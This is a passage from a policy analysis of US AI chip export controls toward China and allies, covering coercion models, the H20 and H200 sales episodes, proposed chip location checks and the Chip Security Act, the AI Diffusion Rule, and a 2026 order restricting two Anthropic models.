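limit = (*t* + *a* − 1) × *P*

Suppose the punishment would cost the target 100 and the chance of punishment for defiance is 0.9.

| Chance of relief for compliance (*a*) | Most the target would give up |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

The threat is the same in every row. In the last row, the target is about as likely to suffer if it complies as if it refuses, so it has no reason to give up anything.

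A harsher punishment helps in the middle row but not in the last. If *P* doubles to 200, the limit rises from 30 to 60 when the chance of relief is 0.4, and stays at 0 when it is 0.1. This fits Iran's experience. In 2003 Iran feared an invasion, and a fairly small chance of avoiding one was worth a concession. After 2018 it faced sanctions that it expected to continue whatever it did.

The model also shows the assurance dilemma. Suppose an official tries to look tougher by raising the chance of punishment from 0.9 to 0.95, but this also lowers the chance of relief from 0.9 to 0.7. The limit falls from 80 to 65, so the tougher policy wins less.

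For a ban already in force, *t* is the chance that the ban will continue if the target does nothing. The target may think this chance is low if exporters are lobbying hard to end the ban. At a *t* of 0.5, even a very good assurance of 0.9 gives a limit of only 40. An unpredictable government can therefore be at a double disadvantage, because its rivals expect it to break its promises and to drop its threats.

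A high chance of relief can win large concessions, as it did from the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for breaking a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not operate without American parts, and stopped most of its business within weeks. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board. The department lifted the ban in July. The Senate had meanwhile nearly broken the bargain by voting to restore the ban, but it dropped the attempt in negotiations with the House.

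The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 on national security grounds, and President Trump then suggested the company might be included in a trade deal. Huawei could not know what would get it off the list, or whether anything would, and it began replacing its American suppliers.

ZTE's case is a limited guide because the demand was about money and management, and the company's survival was at stake. The Chinese government would lose far more by conceding on Taiwan or its armed forces, so even an excellent assurance might not persuade it.

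### Whether to keep buying

A target that faces no demand still has to decide whether to rely on foreign suppliers. A simple rule for a buyer is to build its own substitute if:

chance of a cut-off × loss from a cut-off > extra cost of building

Suppose a Chinese cloud company would lose $10 billion if it could no longer buy American chips, and helping to develop a domestic alternative would cost it $2 billion more than buying from Nvidia. It should keep buying from Nvidia if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 20%, and help develop the alternative if it thinks the chance is higher. These figures are only illustrative, and a real company would probably do some of both.

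The company's effort to build its own AI chips may fail, and American controls on chipmaking tools make failure more likely. If the company thinks it has only a 40% chance of success, the cut-off has to be more than 50% likely to justify the same spending. The company can also stockpile chips, which is cheaper than building them and works quickly, though the stockpile becomes outdated within a few years.

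Doubts about honesty have a similar effect, but the loss depends on who uses the chip. A company that uses chips to recommend videos may not care much about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden switch. The people running an electricity grid or a missile force would care a great deal. A government might therefore ban foreign chips from sensitive uses and allow them for everything else.

The target's trust matters only for goods it can still buy. If a presumption of denial already blocks the B300, a Chinese company doesn't have to estimate the chance of losing it. But a ban on a few products can make buyers worry about losing the many that remain on sale, such as less powerful chips, design software and older chipmaking machines.

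### Expecting the next dispute

A target may refuse to comply even if it completely trusts the promise of relief. Drezner attributes this to states looking ahead to later disputes. If the target expects many more quarrels with the controlling state, a concession now may weaken it in the next one, either because it has given up something useful or because it has shown that it yields to pressure.

Expecting later disputes also makes the controlling state more willing to impose sanctions, since it worries about its position in them. Drezner calls the result a paradox because states are most eager to sanction adversaries, from whom they gain the least, and rarely sanction allies, although those sanctions often succeed.

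Drezner opens with two cases. The United Nations sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 cost the country about half its national income, but Saddam still would not withdraw. In 1991 and 1992 the United States withheld $10 billion of loan guarantees from Israel, and a new Israeli government agreed to freeze construction of new settlements. The second punishment was much milder and came from only one country.

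The two cases differ in too many ways to prove the theory. Israel had an election in between, and Iraq had a dictator whom the United States openly wanted gone. Drezner (1998) also tested the theory statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* and found strong support for it. Morgan and Kobayashi's results are a reason for caution about this whole way of thinking. They tested predictions from a different bargaining model of sanctions and found no support, and the two sides seemed to pay very little attention to each other.

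In the model of compliance above, Drezner's point means that the target loses more by complying, while its chance of relief stays the same. This matters for policy because an American president could make an assurance more credible by keeping promises for some years, but that record would not persuade China to give up something it expected to need in a conflict with the United States.

Drezner's theory fits the chip controls well so far. The United States has been very willing to impose them, and has won few concessions apart from China's agreement to license rare earth exports, which reversed a restriction China had recently imposed. But American officials often wanted to deny China the technology, and where they sought no concessions, the lack of them does not mean the controls failed.

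### Why a dominant supplier might tie its own hands

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what happens when everyone expects a dominant state, called the hegemon, to coerce other countries. Those countries first decide how much to rely on the hegemon's goods or on their own alternatives. The hegemon then threatens to cut them off unless they pay money, restrict their trade or make political concessions.

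The hegemon gains most when other countries have no good alternative. It therefore wants to make its own products cheap and attractive and to discourage foreign ones, much as Lutnick proposed to do with Chinese developers. Other governments anticipate this, so they subsidise their own alternatives and restrict use of the hegemon's products, even though these are better. In the simplest version of the model, every country stops using the hegemon's system, and all end up worse off than if nobody had used threats or defences.

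The hegemon may want to promise that it will demand little, but it moves last, and once other countries depend on it, it has every reason to demand more. Clayton and colleagues show that it gains if it can bind itself in advance, for example through the rules of an international organisation. Other countries then keep using its products, and it retains more power than it would without limits.

The simplest version of the model applies to payment systems, which become more useful as more people join them. Nvidia's CUDA software is similar, because every new programmer who uses it adds to the stock of programs and know-how. In the model, however, any country can provide its own alternative if it accepts a worse one. China cannot yet make enough good chips at any price, so it has not been free to leave as those countries are. The model also describes a hegemon that wants to sell, and it explains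 little about one that wants to withhold its technology.

Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon's power grows disproportionately as it approaches complete control of a product, so supplying 95% of it gives much more power than supplying 85%. A country that loses a supplier of 95% of its chips has 5 left out of every 100, while one that loses a supplier of 85% has 15, three times as many. A target can therefore greatly reduce the pressure on itself by building a fairly small domestic industry.

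Nvidia had a 90% share of China's AI compute before the controls, which put the United States near the top of this curve. Each Ascend chip that Huawei adds weakens an American threat to stop selling chips, but does much less to make up for those the United States already refuses to sell, as Huawei's small share of world output shows.

### What survives distrust

The shortage a ban creates doesn't depend on what the target believes. A chip factory without spare parts stops working even if its managers think the American government is bluffing. A ban also raises the price of smuggled chips, slows training runs and causes months of delay whatever the target believes, as long as foreign suppliers obey the rules and the target can't make its own equivalent.

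Distrust can temporarily worsen China's chip shortage. If a Chinese company turns down legal American chips because it fears a supply cut-off or a hidden kill switch, and Huawei has none to spare, the company has less compute than American law allows. In the long run, that decision gives Huawei a customer and helps it improve its chips. Distrust would then make it easier to deny China compute for a few years, but harder after that.

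Effects that depend on the target's choices are much more fragile. A state can't use a ban to win a concession if the target expects the ban to stay even if it concedes, and it can't keep a customer dependent if the customer expects to lose its supply. It also loses the revenue when the customer stops buying. Washington can't easily keep the methods it uses for one aim from undermining another. If it withdraws a permitted chip to gain an advantage in trade talks, the buyers who were supposed to become dependent on that chip will remember that their supply can be cut off.

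### Do rivals ever trust each other?

A sceptic could say that none of this matters, because China was never going to trust the United States with something as important as computing. If trust was always near zero, American behaviour cannot have reduced it, and the United States lost no influence by imposing the controls.

But an assurance doesn't have to be perfect to matter. In the model, the target would give up 30 when it thought the chance of relief was only 0.4. Pauly describes every concession as a gamble, and some enemies have taken that gamble. Qaddafi deeply distrusted the Americans but made the deal anyway. His distrust was well founded, since American and British aircraft helped overthrow him eight years later. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Nikita Khrushchev was already preparing to withdraw Soviet missiles in return for President Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba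 when he learned that Kennedy would also remove American missiles from Turkey. Pauly concludes that the promise mattered more than the missile trade, although this is a minority view among historians.

Pauly counts 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes by threats, of which 15 won at least some concession. The count is limited evidence that distrustful states can be made to bargain, because it includes American allies such as Taiwan and South Korea, and Pauly uses it to choose cases rather than to prove the theory.

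Rivals can also bargain without much trust if each can punish the other for cheating. Pauly calls such bargains "mutually renegable". The 2025 exchange of design software for rare earth magnets was probably one, since either side could have restored its restriction within days. The threat of retaliation protects a swap of one restriction for another, but a deal that either side can undo so quickly is a poor basis for building a data centre that has to run for years.

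The sceptic has a stronger case about the Chinese government's decision to develop its own chips. Under the rule for buyers, Beijing had evidently decided by 2014 that the risk of depending on foreign suppliers was worth spending money to avoid. Raising its estimate of that risk from, say, 50% to 80% would not have changed the decision, though it might have changed how much Beijing spent.

Chinese companies had not reached the same conclusion. They had kept buying Nvidia's chips until the controls began, partly because a cut-off seemed unlikely. They therefore had much more trust to lose than the government did, and they were the customers Huawei needed.

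## The H20 and H200: what happened when the United States offered to sell again

The United States offered China two AI chips it had earlier restricted, the H20 in July 2025 and the much more powerful H200 that December. China's biggest technology companies wanted both, but their government let in very few. The two offers show how a country targeted by export controls can respond when those controls are loosened.

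### The H20 in 2025

When BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, the company held a large stock of the chips that it could sell only in China. It took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. Jensen Huang lobbied against the restriction, and in mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

Two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20. A back door is a hidden way to enter or control a system without its owner's permission. The regulator published no technical evidence. It pointed to American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and to unnamed American experts who, it said, considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature.

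In May, Senator Tom Cotton had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist, had told Reuters that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Nvidia denied the allegation in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It argued that hidden controls would help hackers.

In August President Trump said he had asked for 20% of the proceeds from H20 sales and Huang had negotiated him down to 15%. By then Chinese officials were advising companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that some of China's leaders were insulted by Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted", and that the remark had helped turn them against the chip. In September the cyberspace regulator told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro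 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

### The H200 offer and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the US government would take 25% of the sales revenue. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing score.

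The 15% arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for export licences. For the H200, the United States collects the money through an import tariff instead. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, to the United States, pays a 25% tariff and then sends them on to China. The January 2026 rule provides an official reason for this route by requiring a laboratory in the United States to test a sample.

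Besides capping shipments to China, the rule protects American buyers by requiring exporters to certify that their Chinese sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.

Beijing at first discouraged purchases. Reuters reported in January that customs officers had told shipping agents the H200 was not permitted, and that officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Yet Chinese companies had reportedly already ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each.

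By May, Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that this "very small quantity" included chips sent to Hong Kong.

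Deliveries picked up in August, when ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, apparently because Beijing insisted.

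In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China under its export law since 2020, so the remaining barrier was China's import approval.

| What the figure counts | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| American licences for ten companies | Up to about 1,000,000 |
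| Chinese import approvals expected in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $27,000 a chip | About 89,000 |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 10,000 each |

Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter came to $2.4 billion, but 600,000 chips at $27,000 each would be worth about $16 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the estimate from two unnamed people was too high.

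On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors, "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". (Hopper is the generation that includes the H200.) Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The announcement came five days after Huang's resignation and one day after BIS released its rule on remote access, so Nvidia may have been avoiding political trouble. It may also have seen little point in shipping more chips that would sit in a warehouse.

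In early December 2026 the H200 was still legally available case by case.

### The companies wanted the chips

The Chinese government was reluctant to allow H200 purchases, but Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Chips normally lose value as they age, but the H200's price rose because companies needed computing power and Beijing was holding back the legal supply.

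Public bodies wanted Nvidia's chips too. A Reuters review of more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures found Chinese projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) built around restricted Nvidia processors. The buyers included universities and ventures backed by local governments, according to *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026). The total overstates spending on chips because it includes buildings, power systems and projects not yet started. Still, the review shows that parts of the Chinese state were planning to use hardware that another part had called unsafe.

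So the behaviour that needs explaining is the central government's. Four motives could account for it, and each predicts something different.

| Beijing's motive | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear of another cut-off | Import chips while they are available, but avoid services that need a constant supply |
| Fear of tampered hardware | Avoid all Nvidia chips, starting with government and military users |
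| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Admit chips only for work that Chinese ones do badly |
| Bargaining | Loosen or tighten import limits as trade talks progress |

### Testing the explanations

Fear of tampering is a poor explanation for what companies did. A company that suspected Nvidia's chips of copying data should have been just as worried about using them in Malaysia, yet Chinese companies kept renting them there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, some of which may have been in foreign data centres. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, which they can buy without a licence, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

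Remote shutdown is a separate worry, and renting is weaker evidence about it, because anyone who rents a chip already accepts that the operator can turn it off. Chinese security officials have to consider power grids and hospitals, so they may sincerely fear a danger that ByteDance can ignore. This fits the August 2025 guidance, which was strictest about government work, but it doesn't explain why officials later allowed in some H200s, a more powerful Nvidia chip.

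Fear of a cut-off was reasonable. The United States restricted H20 sales and then allowed them again within four months in 2025, and H200 shipments stopped less than a year after Trump offered them. But a buyer who fears only a cut-off should stockpile chips, which keep working after sales stop, as Chinese companies had done with high-bandwidth memory. Leaving 600,000 processors in Hong Kong makes sense only if the Chinese government had another reason to keep them out.

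A desire to protect Chinese chipmakers best explains Beijing's limits on H200 purchases. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials had told companies they could get limited numbers of H200s for training models and should give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Chinese chips are worst at training, while Huawei can most easily find customers for inference. The rule about keeping chips outside the mainland also fits this explanation, because it let companies use the computing power while reserving mainland data centres for Chinese hardware. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, has likewise argued that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than depend on better ones from Nvidia.

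The RTX orders don't fit this explanation well, because those cards are suited to inference and would compete directly with Huawei's. Beijing might still block delivery. It might also let the cards in because Huawei cannot meet demand, in which case the protection is less strict than it appears.

Some evidence suggests that China was bargaining. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that China wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Refusing the H20 might have shown Washington that a weak finished chip was a poor substitute for the memory China needed to make its own chips. But no public evidence shows that Beijing tied H200 imports to a particular demand. The large shipments were still pending in November 2026, when Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration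 moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

China's fear of a cut-off is hard to separate completely from protectionism, because a government that expects to lose its foreign supplier has a good reason to protect a domestic one. If Washington could guarantee supply for ten years, China would have no reason to keep its market closed unless it wanted a chip industry for its own sake. Nobody can give that guarantee, so it's impossible to tell from this episode how much of China's policy came from distrust.

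### The case for selling

The best argument for selling is that every developer who works on Nvidia's chips helps improve its software, CUDA, rather than Huawei's alternative. By selling a chip one generation behind its best, the United States could keep its lead, deny Huawei those developers and earn money to design the next chip. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". In December, according to Techkoll, he similarly argued to Congress that access to older chips would keep China dependent on American infrastructure.

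The argument was right about the companies, which bought American chips when they could and were still trying to after a year of official discouragement. Three million RTX cards would have tied many programmers to CUDA for years.

The argument for selling was flawed because the United States could not make China dependent on American chips without Beijing's consent, which Beijing had little reason to give. The Chinese government knows about this aim, which the American commerce secretary stated on television, and it can limit imports to the amount it considers safe. If Beijing allows H200 imports for training but reserves inference for Chinese chips, Huawei keeps the customers that the policy was meant to take away. Selling could still slow Huawei somewhat, because engineers who train on CUDA have less reason to learn Huawei's software.

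The revenue was also modest. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in about $600 million if customs valued them at their selling price.

### The case for refusing

Opponents of the sales argued that China would buy the chips, use them to train better models, and switch to its own chips as soon as it could. On this view, the United States would give up part of its lead without keeping China dependent on American chips.

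The part of this prediction about replacement has held up well. Beijing did not slow its support for Chinese chipmakers when the H200 became available, and the July guidance closely resembles the plan its American critics had warned of. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have given China about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output, given that an H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100.

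But China didn't take most of the chips. By keeping them out, Beijing partly achieved what the American controls were meant to do, and hurt its own AI companies. The shipments so far have been nearly harmless, but that depends on a Chinese decision that could change in a week. While the offer stands, Beijing can buy chips when it most needs them, such as for a large training run that Huawei's chips can't handle. Those who want to keep advanced chips from China therefore have reason to worry about the offer even when few chips are being shipped.

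### How a chip could report where it is

American officials would have less to fear from selling chips, at least to third countries, if they could tell where the chips went. The most discussed method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the answer took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

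distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer.

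This check would have caught the dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment, because an empty box has no key to sign with. But anyone who extracted a chip's key could answer from Singapore while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A chip that doesn't answer may have been smuggled or just unplugged. The check also can't detect a Chinese company using a chip over a network, because the chip is where it should be.

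Other mechanisms would control what the chip does. A chip could require a signed digital licence that covers a fixed amount of computing, and stop or slow down when the licence runs out. The seller could then disable the chip by not issuing another licence. A Ukrainian dealer did something similar after Russian troops took its tractors and combine harvesters in 2022. Its staff locked the machines remotely, and they wouldn't start when they reached Chechnya.

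| Mechanism | What the seller gains | What the buyer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Evidence that the chip is in a permitted place | Disclosing where its chips are |
| Expiring licence | The power to stop the chip after the sale | Losing its data centre in a dispute |
| Fixed limit on links to other chips | Assurance that the chip can't join a large cluster | Freedom to rearrange or resell its chips |

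A fixed limit on links is unusual because it requires no contact with the seller after the sale. The buyer gets a weaker product but knows exactly how weak it is when buying it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is one of the three chip bills in the defence bill. Neither chamber had voted on the defence bill by 9 December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed all three chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

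The Chip Security Act is more flexible than its reputation suggests, because the Commerce Department could satisfy it without adding anything to the chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. It gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce chooses among the permitted mechanisms, which include periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice so that smugglers can't hide the evidence beforehand.

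The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's engineers told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, though he has nothing in writing to support it. The account is believable because Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their own chips, including their location. It is also compatible with the association's objection, since a check can be feasible even if a legal duty to run it on millions of chips is untested.

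### Why the seller's reassurance alarms the buyer

A location check would help the United States trust a buyer in Malaysia, but a Chinese buyer would see it as an American device inside its data centre, controlled from abroad. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing condemned the three bills in July. Even a proposal can cause alarm. When China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited a bill that Congress had not passed and a mechanism that Nvidia had not built.

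An honest buyer loses little by disclosing a chip's location, because the licence already names the address. The larger fear is that the same channel could carry other commands. Inspection can't rule that out, because an H200 has about 80 billion transistors and no practical test of a finished chip can prove that none of them does anything secret. Even if Nvidia's denial is true, a Chinese official can't confirm it.

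This is a version of the assurance dilemma, since a feature that makes American enforcement more credible also makes it harder for buyers to believe an American promise that the hardware does only what they are told it does. That matters little if the aim is to deny China chips, but it undermines any attempt to keep China's developers on American technology. The dilemma is most acute for buyers in countries such as Malaysia, because the United States wants their orders but doubts their honesty.

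### Mechanisms both sides could inspect

Arms control engineers faced this problem long before AI chips. From the 1970s, Gustavus Simmons and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on instruments that would be placed on Soviet soil to detect underground nuclear tests. The Americans had to know that nobody had altered the readings, and the Soviets had to know that the instrument was sending nothing else. Encrypting the messages would have satisfied only the Americans. Simmons's solution was to leave the readings unencrypted, so the Soviets could read them, and add a digital signature that the Soviets could check but not forge. He then found that some signature methods allow a few extra bits to be hidden in the signature, so both sides would also have to agree on the method.

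A location check could work in a similar way. The buyer would route all the chip's messages through its own computer, which would release only a signed reply in the agreed form. To stop the seller from hiding a command in the incoming random number, the computer could scramble that number with a secret number chosen by the buyer, then reveal the secret along with the reply. The seller could still check the signature and the timing, but could no longer choose what the chip received.

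In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues went further and proposed putting a small processor beside the AI chip, in a casing that reacts to tampering, to enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed. The processor's design would be public, and changing the rules would need approval from several parties. This would prevent the United States from switching off a Chinese data centre by itself and China from quietly removing the limits.

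Publishing a design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so the buyer would also want to take some units apart. If a fraction *f* of a shipment contains altered parts and the buyer examines *n* units at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the units are altered, examining 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, provided the examiners can recognise an alteration. Alterations are much easier to recognise in a simple guard processor made by an older process than in an H200, which is why the proposal keeps the guard separate. The buyer would still have to trust the main chip.

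## How distrust spreads to allies and other buyers

American export controls also affect countries that the United States is not trying to hold back. A data-centre company in Malaysia or a bank in France may depend on American chips or AI models, and it too has to guess whether the supply will continue.

A Chinese buyer expects to be cut off because it is the target, but a buyer in a third country can trust Washington's intentions and still lose its supply because American officials are trying to stop a smuggler, a Chinese tenant or a hacker. Good behaviour gives that buyer limited protection, since the next restriction may depend on what somebody else does.

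Drezner's theory implies that a friendly buyer should accept American demands more readily than a rival would, because it expects fewer quarrels later. It can also rarely afford to build its own chips, because a small country has too few customers to share the cost of designing them. A friendly buyer that distrusts the United States is therefore more likely to hedge than to defy it. For example, it may buy from several suppliers or own computers it would otherwise have rented.

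### Satellites and "ITAR-free" parts

Commercial satellites are the best-known earlier case. In the mid-1990s, the American companies Loral and Hughes helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches of American-built satellites. Members of Congress feared that the advice could also improve China's missiles. Congress passed a law that in March 1999 moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's arms list.

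The arms list comes under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR, which have no de minimis share (a minimum level of American content below which the rules don't apply), so one listed American component, however cheap, put a whole European satellite under US law. Chinese rockets were often the cheapest way to launch, but the satellite's owner needed American permission to use one and had little hope of getting it. The rules applied to allies too, so an American manufacturer needed a licence even to discuss technical details with a Canadian or British customer.

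The French company Alcatel Space, later Thales Alenia Space, responded by replacing the American parts and advertising the result as "ITAR-free". The first such satellite, Apstar 6, launched on a Chinese rocket in 2005. Later customers included Eutelsat of France and Indosat of Indonesia, neither of which the United States was trying to restrict. The label was not entirely reliable. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex paid $8 million to settle charges over unlicensed exports of electronic parts, some of which had ended up in Chinese satellites, and Thales Alenia discontinued the product line.

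American manufacturers blamed ITAR for a large loss of business. By one widely quoted count, their share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 83% before 1999 to 50% by 2008. The Satellite Industry Association, which measured revenue, reported a drop from roughly 60% to 40%.

Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls. Operators order only about twenty large communications satellites a year, so a single order can move the share by five percentage points. Demand also collapsed when the telecommunications bubble burst, and European manufacturers were merging into stronger companies anyway. In a US government survey, companies blamed ITAR for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. That is roughly $600 million a year, a small part of the industry's revenue, though the companies could not count customers who never asked them for a price. The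 controls probably reduced American manufacturers' market share, but nobody has shown by how much.

Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, fifteen years after leaving it. By then, European companies had shown that buyers in friendly countries would pay to avoid American law. This was possible because Europe already had companies that could build a whole satellite.

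Satellite navigation is a similar case in which Europe had to start almost from nothing. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. They take Europe's decision to build its own system, Galileo, as evidence that even allies never fully believe an assurance, though prestige and jobs were also reasons to build it. Galileo offered its first services only in 2016, about fourteen years after European governments agreed to fund its development. Europeans did not give up GPS, and most phones now use both systems.

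### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first attempt to require licenses for AI chip exports to nearly the whole world. Officials wanted to limit how many chips went to countries where Chinese companies might rent them or smuggle them out.

| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners | No licence, if the buyer certified how it would use the chips |
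| Second | Most others, including Poland, Israel, India and Singapore | A small yearly allowance for each buyer, then licences within a national cap |
| Third | China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) allowed each buyer in the second tier 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allowance covered about 1,700 chips, enough for a university or a modest cloud company. The national cap was 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. Approved data-centre operators could import more if they met American security standards.

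The rule also controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models with published weights, since anyone could already download them. The control extended to weights produced abroad on chips subject to American export controls, even if a developer had since trained them further. If a Polish company had trained such a model in Warsaw on Nvidia's chips, it would have needed American permission to send its own weights to a customer in Brazil. Hardly any company outside the United States and China was close to the threshold, but foreign buyers could see from the rule that American law could apply to what they made with the chips.

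Ten members of the European Union were in the first tier and seventeen in the second, although the EU is a single market and many of the seventeen belong to NATO. The European Commission objected that selling chips to Europe was no security risk to the United States. Poland protested, and so did Nvidia, which stood to lose sales.

In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said a replacement would follow but, as Morrison Foerster notes, never fully settled what the replacement would be. Buyers in the second tier could now import more chips than the rule would have allowed. But they had lost a published limit to plan around, and a bank financing a data centre may prefer a known cap to an unlimited supply that officials could stop at any time.

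When BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, it dropped the control on model weights but kept the rule's claim of worldwide authority over AI chips made abroad with American technology. Most countries still need no licence for those chips, but the claim makes it easier for BIS to extend the licence requirement to more countries, as it did to five in the same document.

### The order to withdraw two AI models

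On 12 June 2026 BIS sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to require a single company to get a licence for particular exports without publishing a rule. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had released to the public days earlier. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

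Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including customers who used them through the large cloud platforms. On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. International users got Fable back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

The government was concerned that someone had found a way round the safeguards, which might have let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. French and Japanese companies lost a service because of a danger that could have come from any user, not because of anything France or Japan had done. At first the order made no exceptions for allies.

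Woodward and Rogoyski report that French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. They conclude that governments should assume that another state can revoke their access to the best models. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and running capable models on domestic computers for essential work, which they estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training a leading model would cost billions, and the cost would rise every year.

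American think tanks were also critical, but disagreed about the main problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* blames the lack of a federal law on AI, which leaves officials to improvise with export controls. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* emphasises other countries' dependence on the United States, and expects some of them to turn to Chinese AI. If the main problem is the missing law, Congress could reassure allies by setting published criteria and a notice period. But clearer rules would not satisfy a government that objects to needing another country's permission.

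The order did little direct damage, since it lasted nineteen days and affected two models, one of which the public had barely begun to use. BIS had not previously treated remote use of a computer as an export, so a foreign company renting an American model had little reason to see export law as a threat. But a cautious buyer now has to plan for the possibility that a model will be withdrawn and that its supplier will be unable to predict or prevent it.

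### Reactions to the November 2026 licences

The licence requirement of November 2026 applied to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. None of their governments is known to have told companies to ignore it, whereas European governments did tell companies to ignore the restrictions in the pipeline dispute of 1982.

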